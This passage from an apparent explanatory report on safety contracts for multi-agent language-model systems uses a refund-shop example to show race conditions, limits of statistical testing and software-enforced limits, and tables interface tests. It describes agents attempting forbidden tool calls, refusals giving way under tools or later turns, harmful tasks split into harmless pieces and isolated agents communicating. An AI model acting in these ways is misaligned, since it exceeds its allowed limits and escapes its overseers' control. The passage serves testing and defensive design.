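| Limit service (ordinary code) | Payment records are correct | Reports the price paid minus earlier refunds |
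| Agent (language model) | The reported limit is correct | Never requests more than the limit |
| Payment service (ordinary code) | The request is within the limit | Pays the requested amount once and records it |

If the customer paid *P* and has already received *R* in refunds, the limit service reports *P* − *R*. The agent requests an amount *x* no larger than this, and the payment service pays it. The total refunded is now *R* + *x*, which is at most *P*. The same argument applies to every later refund, so the total can never exceed *P*.

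Now suppose the shop adds a second agent. A customer who paid £100 asks each agent for £80 back. Both agents check the limit before either requests a payment, both see £100, and the shop pays out £160. Each agent has kept its guarantee. The proof fails because it depends on an unstated assumption that *R* stays the same between the check and the payment, which was true when one agent handled one request at a time. Tests of either agent alone would not have revealed the problem.

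The agent's guarantee is also much harder to establish than the others. Engineers can often check a short piece of ordinary code against its contract for every input within set bounds. *Agentic Model Checking* (2026) does this using a language model to help direct the work and a conventional solver to do the checking. No comparable method exists for the language model in the shop. If the model made no excessive request in 1,000 tests, the shop could conclude with 95% confidence only that the rate of such requests is below about 0.3%, and only for customers like those in the tests. That would still allow about 3,000 violations in a million refunds.

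The shop can solve both problems by changing the payment service. If the service processes each order's refunds one at a time and rejects any request above *P* − *R* at the moment of payment, the total stays within the price whatever the agents do, so the proof no longer depends on the language model. Cartagena and Teixeira's results support this kind of design. When they added software that blocked forbidden tool calls, the models attempted just as many forbidden calls as before, so the protection came entirely from the software.

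Ordinary code cannot enforce every guarantee. Suppose the shop refunds only goods that arrived damaged, and customers describe the damage in their own words. Deciding whether a description meets the policy takes judgement, which is why the shop uses a language model. An agent that believed every story would stay within all the limits and still refund every customer. Nobody can yet show that a language model will keep the contract "request a refund only when the policy allows it". *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) describes contracts as standard in verifying conventional software, but lists adapting them to language models as an open challenge.

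*A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) argues for one possible answer, a contract that holds with a stated probability. If three parts each break their guarantee in at most 0.3% of cases, at least one guarantee is broken in at most 0.9% of cases, even if the failures tend to happen together. Adding failure rates is therefore safer than the milestone method's approach of multiplying success rates. But the 0.3% has to hold in real use, with messages from other agents and from people trying to mislead the model. The experiments on refusals show how easily such a rate can change.

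### Testing the joins

Contracts are useful even when nobody can prove that they hold, because each one gives evaluators something specific to test. Tests at the interfaces are the most likely to expose the failures above. As with a weak bond, an interface can fail even when the parts on both sides are sound.

| Failure | Interface test |
|---|---|
| The model refuses in chat but acts when it has tools | Make the same request in chat, with one tool, and in the full scaffold with a realistic history, and score the actions |
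| A refusal gives way later | Continue the run after the first refusal |
| Specialists carry out a harmful task in harmless pieces | Give specialists the same instruction with and without the overall purpose, and compare how often they refuse |
| Information gets lost between agents | Put an important fact in one agent's documents and check whether the agent that makes the decision acts on it |
| Agents use the same resource at the same time | Make both check the limit before either acts |
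| Isolated agents communicate | Give one agent a unique marker and search the others' records for it |
| Safe models are dangerous in combination | Measure how much harmless help from the capable model improves a weaker one |

The test for lost information should cover every hand-off. In *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent* (2026), the best predictor of a wrong decision was whether the deciding agent had seen the original evidence, and each extra hand-off was another chance to lose it. Passing on the original evidence with the previous agent's conclusion reduces the risk but makes the history longer.

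Testing interfaces takes fewer resources than testing complete tasks, but a system with ten agents has 45 possible pairs, and some failures need three agents or many rounds of messages. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) therefore says companies should test how agents behave together even if each has passed a safety evaluation. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends assembling the agents exactly as the company will use them and running them in a controlled environment for several rounds, since some failures take time to develop.
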